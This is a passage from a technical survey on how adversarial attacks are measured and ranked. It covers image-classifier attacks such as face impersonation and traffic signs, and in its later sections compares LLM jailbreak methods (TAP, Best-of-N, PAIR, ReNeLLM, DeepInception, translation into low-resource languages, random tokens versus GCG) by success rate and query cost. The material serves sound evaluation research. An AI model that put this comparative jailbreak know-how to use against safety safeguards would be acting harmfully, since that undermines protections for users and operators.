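Zhang and Evans also trained networks to do well on these measures. Lin and colleagues seem to have missed this work, because they wrote that they found no defence designed for goals other than the usual targeted and untargeted ones.

The method only scaled to small networks and small perturbations. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the idea to larger ones. In randomized smoothing, a classifier looks at many copies of the input with random noise added, and the most common answer wins. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning class has share $p_A$ of the answers and the most common class on the list has share $p_B$, then no L2 perturbation smaller than

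$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big]$$

can push the input into any class on the list. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the answers for a 120 km/h sign are 80% "120", 15% "80", 3% "stop" and 2% "20". The guarantee against any error at all is 0.47, because "80" is the closest rival. Against a list of "stop" and "20" it is 0.68, and against "20" alone it is 0.72. The guarantee against the list depends entirely on its most likely member, just as an attacker's nearest distance does.

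In practice nobody knows the exact shares, so Xin and colleagues estimate them from samples and use the cautious end of each confidence interval. They build on Zhang and Evans's matrices rather than Lin and colleagues' game, and describe Zhang and Evans's method as the only earlier one to address a similar certification problem.

### Goals on the overall distribution of answers

Some attackers care about how often a model gives each answer over thousands of inputs. A defender who counts the answers may notice if the answer "stop" suddenly becomes five times as common. In *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) found that four common attacks on a speech-command classifier visibly changed how often it gave each answer, and that different attacks could change these frequencies in similar ways. They designed an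 attack that fools the model on individual inputs while producing whatever distribution of answers the attacker wants, such as the model's usual one.

The attacker chooses a transition matrix, in which $t_{ij}$ is the probability of sending an input of class *i* to class *j*. If $p_i$ is the usual share of class *i* and $\tilde p_j$ is the share the attacker wants for class *j*, the matrix has to satisfy

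$$\sum_i p_i\,t_{ij}=\tilde p_j\quad\text{for every } j$$

Suppose a model normally answers "yes" 50% of the time, "no" 30% and "stop" 20%. An attacker can change every "no" and "stop" to "yes", and change 60% of the original "yes" answers to "no" and the other 40% to "stop". Every answer is then wrong, but the model still gives each answer as often as before.

This isn't always possible. If "yes" makes up 60% of the answers before the attack and must still do so afterwards, the other inputs can supply only 40%, so at least 20% of all inputs must stay "yes" and the fooling rate can't exceed 80%. In general, a share of at least $p_i+\tilde p_i-1$ must stay in class *i* whenever that number is positive.

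Vadillo and colleagues use linear programming to find the matrix that has the smallest sum of diagonal entries $t_{ii}$ under a set of linear constraints. Each $t_{ii}$ is the probability that an input from class $i$ stays in that class. Minimising their sum maximises the fooling rate only if all classes are equally common. Otherwise, the program should weight each $t_{ii}$ by $p_i$.

The norm budget also prevents some inputs from reaching some classes. For each input, the attack tries all the classes, discards those out of reach, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If a "yes" recording can't become "stop", it becomes "no" with certainty. Over many inputs, this shifts the totals towards classes that are easy to reach. One of the four versions of the method therefore limits each $t_{ij}$ to the share of class *i* inputs that could reach class *j* in a trial run,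 and relaxes the limit when no matrix would satisfy it. Vadillo and colleagues report that they could closely match any distribution on the speech task and still fool the model most of the time.

An attack that aims for a particular distribution of classes needs two scores, one for how close the resulting distribution is to the intended one and one for the fooling rate. The fooling rate is needed because an attack that does nothing reproduces the usual distribution perfectly. Attacks with a distribution goal are also slow, since they have to attack every class for every input before they can choose. Lin and colleagues' game can't express a distribution goal directly, because it doesn't record how many inputs undergo each change.

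### Who chooses the list

The main weakness of a measure defined over a list of classes is that the score depends on which classes someone chose to include. If the attack tries every class on the list, removing one can raise a model's group-based robustness but never lower it, so a developer could improve the score by leaving out the class that is easiest to reach. The choice matters most for classes that resemble each other. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that in CIFAR-10, cars group with trucks and aeroplanes with ships, so a test on cars will probably give very different results depending on whether "truck" is on the list.

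Lin and colleagues' results show how large the effect can be. In a small version of the vault test, they made four random draws of five burglars and five staff members from the face dataset. They gave the same defended network one more round of training and measured its robustness for each draw, allowing burglars to return.

| Random choice | Robustness before the extra round | Robustness after it |
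|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The network's overall accuracy was 98% in both cases. Whether the extra training helped depended on which people were chosen as burglars and staff. The test tried every combination of one photograph per burglar, but some of the variation may be due to chance because the test set is small, with only 38 photographs of the five staff members in the first choice.

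Lin and colleagues answer that the list should come from the attack the evaluator is worried about, and that different lists give different results because they describe different threats. They also present their measure as a supplement to the usual ones. Their argument about lists is convincing for the traffic signs, where the rule (an order to stop, or at most half the real limit) follows from the harm. It is less convincing for lists drawn at random, which don't describe any real threat. Zhang and Evans had the same difficulty. They designed their matrices themselves because, as they acknowledged, their image datasets were toys with no obvious security application. Even the traffic rule is partly arbitrary, since a cutoff of two thirds of the limit instead of half would add 70 and 80 to the list for a 120 km/h sign.

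Lin and colleagues also noticed that robustness varied widely between lists of the same length. They related this to fairness, since some people would be easier to impersonate than others, but did not settle whether training can even out these differences.

A developer who knows the list can defend against it. Lin and colleagues changed adversarial training so that it penalises the network only for assigning an attacked input to a listed class, and not for harmless mistakes. In the four vault tests, robustness rose to 0.89, 0.65, 0.97 and 0.84, with almost no change in overall accuracy. But a network can get a perfect robustness score by never predicting "stop", so they also report accuracy on unaltered images of the listed classes. A defence trained on one list may also do worse on another, which a test on the training list can't reveal.

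Evaluators can best guard against a conveniently chosen list of classes by setting and justifying the list before they run any attacks, and by publishing the result for every input-target pair they tested. Readers who disagree with the list can then remove classes and recalculate the score. They can't do this with only the average success rate for each pair of classes.

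## Choosing which inputs and targets to attack first

The order in which an evaluator attacks inputs and targets doesn't change the completed table of results, but it does change how many queries an attacker uses if they need only some of the successes and can stop early. Suppose 20 of 100 inputs can each be fooled with 50 queries, while an attack on any of the other 80 uses 1,000 queries and fails. An attacker who needs ten successes and starts with the weak inputs uses 500 queries. An attacker who works in random order tries about 48 inputs on average before reaching the tenth success, using about 38,600 queries. In both cases, the success rate over the whole pool is 20% and the success throughput over the whole pool is the same.

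For an attacker with a K-distinct goal, who must reach K different target classes across a set of inputs, the natural measure is the number of attempts needed:

$$A_K=\min\{m:\ \text{the first } m \text{ attempts reach } K \text{ different target classes}\}$$

For an attacker who needs a certain number of fooled inputs, the evaluator can measure the cost to fool a share *q* of a pool of *N* inputs:

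$$C(q)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of queries spent on the *j*th input in the attacker's order, whether or not the attack succeeds, and *m* is the position in that order at which the number of fooled inputs reaches *qN*.

Both measures depend on both the strength of the attack and the quality of the order. To separate the two, an evaluator can run the same attack on the inputs in random order. If the attack can succeed on *M* of the *N* inputs, a random order reaches the *k*th success after an average of *k*(*N* + 1)/(*M* + 1) inputs.

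### Opening the vault in few attempts

Lin and colleagues counted attack attempts in their vault example, where the burglars must get the system to recognize them as K different employees. They used 10 to 50 burglars and 10 to 50 employees, with one image per burglar. Each attempt was one full targeted attack on one burglar-employee pair. On PubFig, the face dataset, the attack could change only the area covered by glasses frames, and K ranged from 5 to 45. On ImageNet, where object classes stood in for people, K ranged from 2 to 8. Every strategy, including random order, skipped employees whom a burglar had already impersonated.

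They tried three ways of predicting which pairs would work:

- Past success rates. The attacker runs attacks on a separate set of images and records how often each burglar can pass for each employee. The pair with the highest rate goes first.
- Loss before attacking. The attacker runs each burglar's image through the model once and computes the MD loss for every employee. The pair with the smallest loss goes first.
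- Loss after one step. The attacker takes one step of the attack on every pair and then computes the loss. This also picks up how quickly the loss falls.

A pair's loss and past success rate can be combined into one score by multiplying the loss by one minus the rate, with lower scores going first. A pair with a loss of 4 and a past success rate of 30% scores 2.8, so it goes ahead of a pair with a loss of 3.5 and a rate of 10%, which scores 3.15.

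The table shows the attempts each strategy needed as a share of those needed in random order. The ranges cover the settings tested.

| Strategy | PubFig | ImageNet, L2 | ImageNet, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past success rates alone | 13–60% | 24–93% | 11–89% |
| Best strategy | 12–49% | 0.8–4.5% | 1.3–9.4% |

Ranking by past rates alone beat random order but did worse than every other strategy. Past rates are the same for every picture in a class, so they can't be used to tell which picture of a dog is close to being classified as a ship. Taking a step before computing the loss usually helped, but on ImageNet with the L∞ norm it did worse than the plain loss when K was small. Adding past rates to the loss helped on PubFig but made almost no difference on ImageNet. No strategy was best for every K, norm and dataset.

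The savings are probably larger on ImageNet because so few pairs work there that nearly all attempts in a random order fail. The possible savings are smaller on PubFig. No order can reach 45 employees in fewer than 45 attempts, so if a random order needed 100, the best possible saving would be 55%.

#### What the attempt count leaves out

Lin and colleagues calculated these figures only from pools in which K different classes were reachable. They dropped a value of K altogether only if it exceeded the number of staff or was reachable in fewer than 1% of pools. A real attacker doesn't know in advance whether K classes are reachable in a pool. Suppose each pool has 400 pairs and, where success is possible, a random order needs 100 attempts and a good order needs three. If success is impossible in half of all pools, and the attacker tries roughly all 400 pairs in those pools before giving up,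 the average is 250 attempts for the random order and about 202 for the good one. The good order then needs 81% as many attempts as the random order, instead of 3%.

An attacker with a good order would give up much sooner. A fairer measure is therefore the share of all pools, including the impossible ones, in which an order reaches K classes within a set number of attempts.

The attempt count also excludes the computation needed to make the predictions. Calculating the loss before attacking takes only one forward pass per image. Taking one step on each of 400 pairs requires as much computation as four full attacks of 100 steps, which matters if the best order then needs only a handful of attempts. Estimating past success rates takes many full attacks, though the attacker can reuse the estimates for new photographs of the same people.

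Fewer attempts also might not mean fewer alarms. The burglars in this experiment know the model's parameters, so they could run every attack at home and bring only the glasses that worked. The number of attempts would then measure computing time, not the risk of an alarm, unless an attack that worked at home could fail in front of the camera, for example because of a different pose. In that case, past success rates have an advantage because they don't depend on one particular photograph.

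### When each burglar can be used only once

In the results above, one burglar (an input) could impersonate several employees (target classes) in turn. Lin and colleagues also used ImageNet to test a scenario in which the vault checks all K faces at once, so each burglar can impersonate only one employee. The strategies ranked in the same order, and the best needed 0.95% to 3.55% as many attempts as random order under L2 and 2.99% to 6.74% under L∞. The results were similar when burglars could return but one of the K employees had to be a manager.

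With simultaneous checks, however, trying the most promising pair first can be a mistake. The table gives invented chances that each burglar passes for each employee.

| | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar 1 | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Burglar 2 | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Burglar 3 | 10% | 60% | 50% |

Picking the best remaining pair each time means sending burglar 1 as Ann and burglar 3 as Ben, which leaves burglar 2 to impersonate Cleo. If the outcomes are independent, all three succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1, or about 5%. Sending burglar 2 as Ann, burglar 1 as Ben and burglar 3 as Cleo raises this to 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 28%. Although burglar 1 is the best choice for Ann, the second assignment works better because Ann is the only employee burglar 2 has a good chance of impersonating.

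This is a matching problem, because each row may pair with at most one column. The attacker wants the matching with the highest product of chances, and standard algorithms find it without trying every arrangement. If the attacker already knows which pairs succeed, the goal is to choose as many of them as possible without using a row or column twice. By a theorem of Dénes Kőnig, the maximum number of pairs equals the smallest number of rows and columns that together cover every success. In the traffic-sign table at the start, the top row and the "20 km/h" column cover all five successes, so at most two of the three signs can reach different classes at once.

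If burglars may return to impersonate another employee, opening the vault takes only one good impersonator per employee, and the chance in the example rises to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%. In one of four small vault tests on PubFig, Lin and colleagues measured a robustness of 0.27 when burglars could return and 0.72 when they couldn't. The gap in the other three tests was between 0.07 and 0.22. Without changing the model, a bank could therefore make such a vault harder to open by checking all the faces together, so that no burglar can return.

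### Picking the easy inputs

Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, studied an attacker who has a pool of original images ("seeds") and wants to produce a given number of adversarial examples with as few queries as possible. The attacker sees the target model's output probabilities and has some local models trained for the same task.

The attack has two phases. In the first, the attacker makes an adversarial version of each seed on the local models and sends it to the target model, which costs one query per seed. Seeds that fool more of the local models go first, and among equals, those that needed fewer PGD steps. The second phase runs a slower attack on the seeds that failed, starting from the version that already fools the local models. This attack uses many queries to estimate the target model's gradient. The attacker now orders the seeds by their loss on the target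 model. For a targeted attack on class *t*, this is

$$\ell(x,t)=\max\Big(0,\ \max_{i\neq t}\log f(x)_i-\log f(x)_t\Big)$$

where $f(x)_i$ is the probability that the model gives to class *i*. The attacker can compute it from the answers received in the first phase, so the second ordering needs no extra queries.

Choosing seeds is worthwhile because the number of queries they need varies so much. With one such attack on ImageNet, the tenth of the second-phase seeds that needed the fewest queries took 1,522 each on average, compared with 14,828 over all 100 seeds. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 51 and 933.

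The next table gives the total queries needed with a different attack, AutoZOOM. The CIFAR-10 model is adversarially trained and the attack on it is untargeted. The ImageNet model has no defence and the attack is targeted.

| Pool | Successes wanted | Best order in hindsight | Two phases | Random order | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 seeds | 10 | 10 | 20 | 24,054 | 1,656,818 |
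| CIFAR-10, 1,000 seeds | 100 | 108 | 826 | 251,917 | 1,656,818 |
| ImageNet, 100 seeds | 1 | 1 | 28 | 15,046 | 3,029,844 |
| ImageNet, 100 seeds | 10 | 34,949 | 78,844 | 285,855 | 3,029,844 |

Most of the early saving comes from splitting the attack into two phases, not from the order of the seeds. The random-order attacker finishes the slow attack on each seed before moving to the next, while the two-phase attacker first sends one query for every seed. When Suya and colleagues ran this first phase in random order on CIFAR-10, it took 101 queries to find ten successes. Separating the phases thus reduced the number of queries by a factor of about 240, and sorting the seeds reduced it by a further factor of five.

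On ImageNet, sorting may not have helped the first phase. About three of the 100 local examples fooled the target model directly, so finding the first one in random order would take about 23 queries on average. Sorted order took 28, but three or four successes are too few to judge whether sorting helped.

Sorting was more useful in the second phase. On CIFAR-10, after the successes that took few queries, finding ten more took 1,248 queries when the attacker sorted by target loss, 3,465 when sorting by local PGD steps and 26,336 in random order.

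The published random-order figures seem too low for the first success. They match a formula in which *k* successes take (*k* − ½) times the average number of queries per success, rather than *k* times. This lowers the figure for ten successes by only 5%, but it halves the figure for the first. It probably explains an odd result for AutoZOOM on ImageNet without the first phase. The first success took 32,490 queries when Suya and colleagues sorted by target loss, while the published figure for random order is only 22,178. But the attack used 44,354 queries per success on average, and a random order should need about that many for its first, so sorting probably helped.

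If the attacker skips the first phase, sorting seeds by the target's loss takes an extra query per seed to compute that loss. On CIFAR-10, ten successes took 1,070 queries this way, most of them probably spent scoring the 1,000 seeds. An attacker who wants only a few successes from a very large pool would do better to score a sample.

### Picking the easy targets

An attacker with one input and many acceptable classes also has to choose which class to target first. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) argues that AutoAttack, which orders classes by the model's confidence, ignores how quickly changes to the input can close the gap between each class's score and that of the predicted class.

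The argument starts from a linear model, where the logit of class *i* is $w_i\cdot x+b_i$. To change the answer from class ℓ to class *i*, the attacker has to close the gap between their logits. The fastest direction is $w_i-w_\ell$, and each unit of L2 distance in that direction closes the gap by $\|w_i-w_\ell\|$. The required distance is therefore the gap divided by this speed. MALT uses the same ratio for a neural network, with gradients in place of weights:

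$$d_i=\frac{Z_\ell(x)-Z_i(x)}{\|\nabla Z_i(x)-\nabla Z_\ell(x)\|}$$

Suppose the score for "80 km/h" is 2 below the correct class's score, and the gap shrinks by 1 per unit of distance the input moves. The score for "stop" is 5 below, but that gap shrinks by 10 per unit. Ranking the targets by confidence puts "80 km/h" first, even though reaching it takes a distance of 2, compared with 0.5 for "stop".

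MALT computes this ratio for the 100 wrong classes with the highest confidence, then runs APGD on the best nine in order until one attack succeeds. The ratio is exact only for a linear model, so the method relies on the gradient changing little between an image and its adversarial version. In the paper's measurements on two defended networks, the gradient changed very little along random directions and more along adversarial ones. The ratio also assumes L2 distance. The paper's comparison with AutoAttack uses an L∞ budget, for which the exact linear version would divide by the L1 norm of the gradient difference.

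| Dataset and L∞ budget | Models | Extra robust accuracy removed, compared with AutoAttack | Speed relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 4 | 0 to 0.07 percentage points | 3.4 to 3.9 times |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 5 | 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points | 4.9 to 5.2 times |

MALT also fooled the models on every image where AutoAttack did. Its gain in success rate on ImageNet is tiny, at 0.06 percentage points, or three images out of 5,000. On two of the images where only MALT succeeded, the classes it reached ranked 18th and 52nd by confidence, so AutoAttack's targeted runs never tried them.

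The gain in speed is much larger, but it comes from leaving attacks out. In the worst case, AutoAttack makes 9,727 passes through the model per image, including 1,800 for targeted APGD and 5,000 for Square Attack. MALT makes the same 1,800 and adds 100 to sort the classes. Better sorting lets MALT drop the other attacks without losing any successes, at least on these nine models. AutoAttack includes several kinds of attack partly to catch defences that hide their gradients. MALT relies on gradients both to choose targets and to attack them, so using it alone on an unfamiliar defence would be risky.

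On an ImageNet model, MALT's order also produced a larger share of its successes on the first class tried than the order by confidence did, which saves time for an attacker who stops at the first success. Sorting all 1,000 classes instead of the top 100 left the robust accuracy unchanged at 59.84%, so the shortlist of 100 seems long enough. An attacker who will accept only certain classes can rank them by the same ratio.

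MALT's order works less well for a K-distinct goal. If "20 km/h" is the nearest class for every traffic sign, MALT ranks it first for every sign, although only one of those successes counts. The attacker has to skip classes already reached, as in the vault test, or solve the matching problem by minimizing the total of MALT's distances.

### Successes that differ from each other

Counting distinct classes is one way to require variety. An attacker on a spam filter has only one target class, "legitimate", but may still need successes that differ, because a defender who finds one bad email can block everything similar. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, therefore measure an attack by its success rate and by the variety of its successes. They use three measures of variety:

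- the standard deviation, which is the typical distance of successes from their average;
- the average distance from each success to its five nearest neighbours;
- the average length of a link in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that joins all the successes.

Four successes on a line are enough to show how these differ. The example uses one nearest neighbour instead of five.

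| Positions of the successes | Standard deviation | Nearest neighbour | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 10, 11 | 5.8 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 0, 4.5, 9, 13.5 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The standard deviation can't distinguish two tight pairs from four evenly spread points, and the nearest-neighbour distance can't distinguish two tight pairs from one tight group. The spanning tree separates all three cases.

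Sethi and Kantardzic tested whether varying the attack samples helps against a blacklist. Their "anchor points" attack makes small changes to inputs that have already got through and mixes them together. Their "reverse engineering" attack trains a substitute model and uses it to search more widely. Each attack sent 2,000 samples, the defender blacklisted them and everything close to them, and the attack then sent 2,000 more. Before the blacklist, anchor points had the higher success rate, averaging about 98% against 91% over ten datasets. The blacklist then stopped an average of 45% of the new anchor-points successes, but none of the reverse-engineering successes on eight of the ten datasets. Reverse engineering was therefore the better attack for a long campaign.

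These were small tables of data with 8 to 61 features, so the size of the effect may not carry over to images or text. The variety scores also depend on how the evaluator scales the features. They don't measure the number of successes, so they are useful only alongside that count. For example, an attack with only two successes gets an excellent spanning tree score if the two are far apart.

Attacking the easiest inputs first may reduce the variety of the successes. If the easiest inputs in a pool are all cats, the first ten successes will all be cats. An attacker who needs variety can set a quota for each class or skip inputs that resemble earlier successes, and should include the extra queries in the attack's total.

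### Easy successes and typical inputs

Measuring early successes can exaggerate the danger to the rest of the pool. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, Suya and colleagues' first ten successes took about two queries each, and the first hundred took about eight each. Over the whole pool, the attack used about 2,500 queries per success and failed on roughly a third of the images within the 4,000-query limit. A report that two queries are enough to fool the model would be true for only about 1% of the images.

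Whether this is an exaggeration depends on who chooses the input. A spammer can send whichever emails get through most easily, so the right measure is the effort those emails take. Someone worried about being impersonated by one particular burglar needs to know the effort required for that pair of faces, which results from the easiest tenth of a pool don't measure.

The effort needed for the first few successes also depends on the size of the pool. Ten successes are the easiest 1% of 1,000 images but the easiest 0.01% of 100,000, so the same model will usually look weaker when the attacker has more images to choose from. Fixing the share of the pool instead of the number of successes makes results from different pools easier to compare. Publishing the whole curve of effort against share fooled is better still, including the point where this share stops rising because the attack fails on the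 remaining inputs. A second curve for the same attack in random order shows how much of the early advantage comes from choosing inputs rather than from the attack itself.

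## When two measures rank attacks differently

The top-ranked attack can change with gradient prediction, a larger batch in a multi-attack, a new entry in AttackBench's pool, or a few more attempts per prompt. Every measure uses only one part of an attack's results, so two measures can rank two attacks differently whenever neither attack is better in every part.

In the invented example below, three attacks each run once on each of the same 100 inputs, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. A run succeeds if it makes the model classify the input as any of ten target classes.

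| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs fooled | **80** | 20 | 60 |
| Seconds per input | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Successes per second | 0.08 | **0.4** | 0.03 |
| Median distance over all inputs | 8/255 | none | **5/255** |
| Target classes reached | 9 | 2 | not recorded |

Attack A ranks first on ASR, B on success throughput and C on median distance. B has no finite median distance because it fails on more than half the inputs.

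C's win on median distance is the least certain. A always uses the whole budget, so all its successes have a distance of 8/255, even on inputs where a much smaller change would have worked. C fools at least 50 inputs within 5/255. If A fooled 70 with a budget of 5/255, C's lead would disappear. An evaluator has to run A at several budgets before comparing medians, and count the time those runs take.

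If a vault needs three different employees to open it, A is the only attack known to work. B is known to fail, and C might fail too, because its 60 successes could all be in one class. To find out, the evaluator needs the class of each success. The time the attacker needs depends on how the successes are spread across classes, as well as on how many classes they reach. If A's successes are spread evenly over nine classes, it reaches a third class after about 42 seconds on average. If 72 of them are in one class and the other eight classes have one each, it takes nearly four minutes.

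### When the faster attack wins

Let $s$ be the number of inputs an attack fools out of $n$, and $t$ its time per input. B has the higher success throughput when

$$\frac{s_B}{n\,t_B}>\frac{s_A}{n\,t_A},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{s_B}{s_A}>\frac{t_B}{t_A}$$

B has a quarter of A's successes but takes a twentieth of the time, so it achieves five times as many successes per second. Its rate would stay higher than A's as long as it took less than 2.5 seconds per input. If checking each result adds the same time to both attacks, B's rate falls below A's once checking takes more than about 2.7 seconds.

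By this condition, an attack that takes almost no time to run has the higher throughput even if it rarely works. Ciosek and colleagues tried adding random tokens to HarmBench requests, without any search. This worked on 8.1% of requests to Llama-2-7B, compared with 17.2% for GCG with exact gradients. They left the throughput of the random tokens undefined, but it would almost certainly have been far above GCG's 0.02 successes per second if they had timed it.

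On a fixed pool, the expected number of successes after $T$ seconds is

$$S(T)=s\cdot\min\!\Big(\frac{T}{n\,t},\,1\Big)$$

| Deadline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 4 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 250 seconds | 20 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 seconds | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| 2,000 seconds | 80 | 20 | 60 |

B finishes the pool after 50 seconds and stays at 20 successes. A catches up after 20/0.08 = 250 seconds and leads from then on. The ranking always reverses at some point when the attack with the higher throughput has fewer successes in total.

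The fastest attack also depends on how many successes are required. For ten successes, B needs about 24 seconds on average and A needs about 125. A is the fastest for any number from 21 to 80, and no single attack gets more than 80.

Attack B takes about 25 seconds to reach two classes, even if 19 of its 20 successes are in the same class, while attack A takes about 26 seconds if its successes are evenly spread. For three to nine classes, A is the only known choice.

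With a budget of 8/255, C does not rank first under any of these goals. With a budget of 5/255, C has at least 50 successes, and A, as run here, has none.

### Running the fast attack first

The attacker can also run B first and then run A on the inputs B didn't fool, just as MDMAX can come before an attack on every listed class. Running B on all 100 inputs takes 50 seconds and fools 20 of them. Running A on the other 80 takes 800 seconds, so the total is 850 seconds instead of the 1,000 that A would take alone. Together they fool at least the 80 inputs that A would fool alone, and all 100 if B's 20 are exactly the ones A can't fool.

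With a deadline of 250 seconds, the combination gets 35 to 40 successes, compared with 20 for either attack alone.

Running B first costs $n\,t_B$ seconds and saves $s_B\,t_A$, because A can skip the inputs that B has fooled. It saves time on the whole pool when

$$\frac{s_B}{n}>\frac{t_B}{t_A}$$

This condition is stricter than the one for throughput, because $n$ is at least as large as $s_A$. If B fooled only five inputs, it would still have a higher throughput than A, but running it first would save no time.

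However, skipping A on the inputs that B has already fooled can lose classes. Suppose the 60 inputs that only A can fool all become "dog", and A's other eight classes come from the 20 inputs that B fools first. If B turns those 20 into "dog" and "cat", the combination reaches only two classes, while A alone reaches nine. An attacker who needs different classes should also run A on the inputs that B fools.

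With more than two attacks, there are too many combinations to try them all. Scionis and colleagues build theirs greedily. They start with no attacks and repeatedly raise one attack's query allowance, choosing the change with the largest

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{increase in mean optimality}}{\text{queries added}}$$

Some attacks received only 100 or 200 of a possible 1,000 queries, because further queries rarely found smaller perturbations. The combinations did almost as well on 13 new models as on the 17 used to choose them, with mean optimality differing by less than 0.4 percentage points. Mean optimality is based on the area under the robustness curve, so an attacker with a fixed budget of 8/255 might do better with a different combination. Liu, Peng and Tang had earlier chosen ensembles for a single budget.

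### When no reversal is possible

Let $S_a(T,\varepsilon)$ be the number of inputs that attack $a$ has fooled by time $T$ with perturbations no larger than ε. Suppose that

$$S_A(T,\varepsilon)\ge S_B(T,\varepsilon)\quad\text{for every } T \text{ and } \varepsilon$$

and that A's successes always cover at least the same classes as B's. A then dominates B. At any common deadline, B can't have a higher ASR, a smaller median distance or a smaller area under its robustness curve. B also can't be the first to reach a given number of successes or, if each input counts for one class, a given number of classes.

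Throughput can still reverse the ranking if the attacks run for different lengths of time. Running B and then A gives at least as many successes as B alone at every moment. But if the combined attack fools 80 inputs in 850 seconds, its throughput over the whole run is 0.09 inputs per second, compared with B's 0.4. Its throughput is lower only because it went on to harder inputs. Dividing both counts by the same length of time removes the reversal.

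Even when this condition holds, an attack can fool more faces in total and still miss the one the attacker cares about. To rule that out, A has to succeed on every input-target pair that B does, at least as early and with a perturbation no larger than B's. The comparison must also hold for each resource that matters, since an attack that takes fewer seconds may need more calls to the model under attack.

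An evaluator can sometimes settle a comparison early. More queries can only lower a model's measured robustness curve, because an attack keeps the smallest perturbation it has found. Scionis and colleagues therefore suggest testing a new defence with 4,000 queries first. If its curve is below that of an older defence tested with 12,000, the new defence is worse and needs no further testing. Likewise, if an attack partway through its run already has more successes at every norm budget than another attack's finished run, more queries can't put it behind.

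### Reversals in published comparisons

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 jailbreaks, giving each the same number of calls to the target model. On 200 HarmBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B, TAP, which uses another language model to search for prompts, succeeded on 60.5% within five calls, while Best-of-N (BoN), which makes random changes to the request, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, BoN succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

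He and colleagues also report the average number of target calls per request, counting 100 for a failure. By this measure TAP is still better at the larger limit, with 16.2 calls to BoN's 27.4. The two measures disagree because the average depends on the whole curve. With a limit of $B$ calls,

$$\text{average calls}=\sum_{b=0}^{B-1}\big(1-\mathrm{ASR}@b\big)$$

where ASR@0 is zero. Each term is the share of requests that still need another call after $b$ calls. An early lead lowers many terms, while BoN's late lead affects only the last few.

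Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a larger reversal on 50 requests to Vicuna-7B. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64%, while DeepInception, which hides the request in a story, succeeded on 32%. But the rewriting attack could use up to 25 responses per request, and DeepInception could use only one. When both could use up to five, DeepInception led by 50 percentage points. To make this change, they also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the result can't be attributed to the number of responses alone.

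The choice of judge changed the order of their attacks just as much. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic ranked first of eight attacks, at 96.0%, when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but last, at 2.7%, when a language model scored how specific and convincing each answer was. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 of the responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

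Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order. It is about −0.46 between these two judges, calculated from the published averages for the eight attacks. With so few attacks, unrelated rankings could easily produce such a value, but one judge's ranking clearly can't be used in place of the other's.

Studies of model rankings use the same statistic. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) compares rankings of language models under different sets of attacks, and compares ranking by the best attack in each scenario with ranking by the average. It concludes that the quality of the attacks affects the ranking more than the choice of scenarios does. Scionis and colleagues found that tripling the number of queries hardly changed the ranking of defended image classifiers, but changing the norm changed it a great deal. The defence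 that ranked first on CIFAR-10 under L∞ was in the bottom half under each of the other three norms.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), replacing one test of adversarial robustness with another substantially changed an overall ranking of models that combined robustness with other qualities, even though the two tests had a high rank correlation (0.64). Nearly all the models scored close to zero on the stronger test, so the few robust ones were many standard deviations above the average, and robustness dominated the combined score.

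### Trade-off frontiers

An evaluator can plot several measures against each other and keep only the attacks on the Pareto frontier, instead of combining the measures into one score. In the invented example, A and B are on the frontier for ASR and throughput, but C isn't because A beats it on both. Adding median distance as a third measure puts C on the frontier too. Apart from ties, an extra measure can add attacks to a frontier but never remove them, so a frontier with many measures may exclude almost no attacks.

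Frontiers also depend on which resource is counted. He and colleagues plot an attack's calls to the target model against its calls to the attacker's own language model when it first reaches a success rate of 30%, 60% or 90%. ReNeLLM generally needs the fewest target calls but many attacker calls, because it may rewrite a request several times before sending it. PAIR needs more target calls and far fewer attacker calls. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) instead measures the average number of tokens per query, which is high for PAIR and low for ReNeLLM. Target calls are the more relevant measure for an attacker worried about account suspension, and tokens for one who pays per token.

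The frontier also depends on the required success rate. Six of the attacks that use a language model reached 60% within 100 target calls, but only three reached 90%, so an attack on the frontier at 60% may not be on it at 90%.

He and colleagues then designed an attack, ReCode, to need few calls of either kind. It succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 target calls, using about seven attacker calls per request. They used a different judge for this test, so the result can't simply be added to the earlier plots.

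Cinà and colleagues report a similar trade-off on images. APGD finds small perturbations but takes more computation than PDPGD. VFGA is very fast because it stops early, but it succeeds less often on more complex models.

### Uncertainty in ranks

Small differences between attacks may be due to which inputs the evaluator happened to use. To check this, the evaluator can resample whole inputs, as described earlier for success rates, rank all the attacks on each resample, and report how often each attack takes each place.

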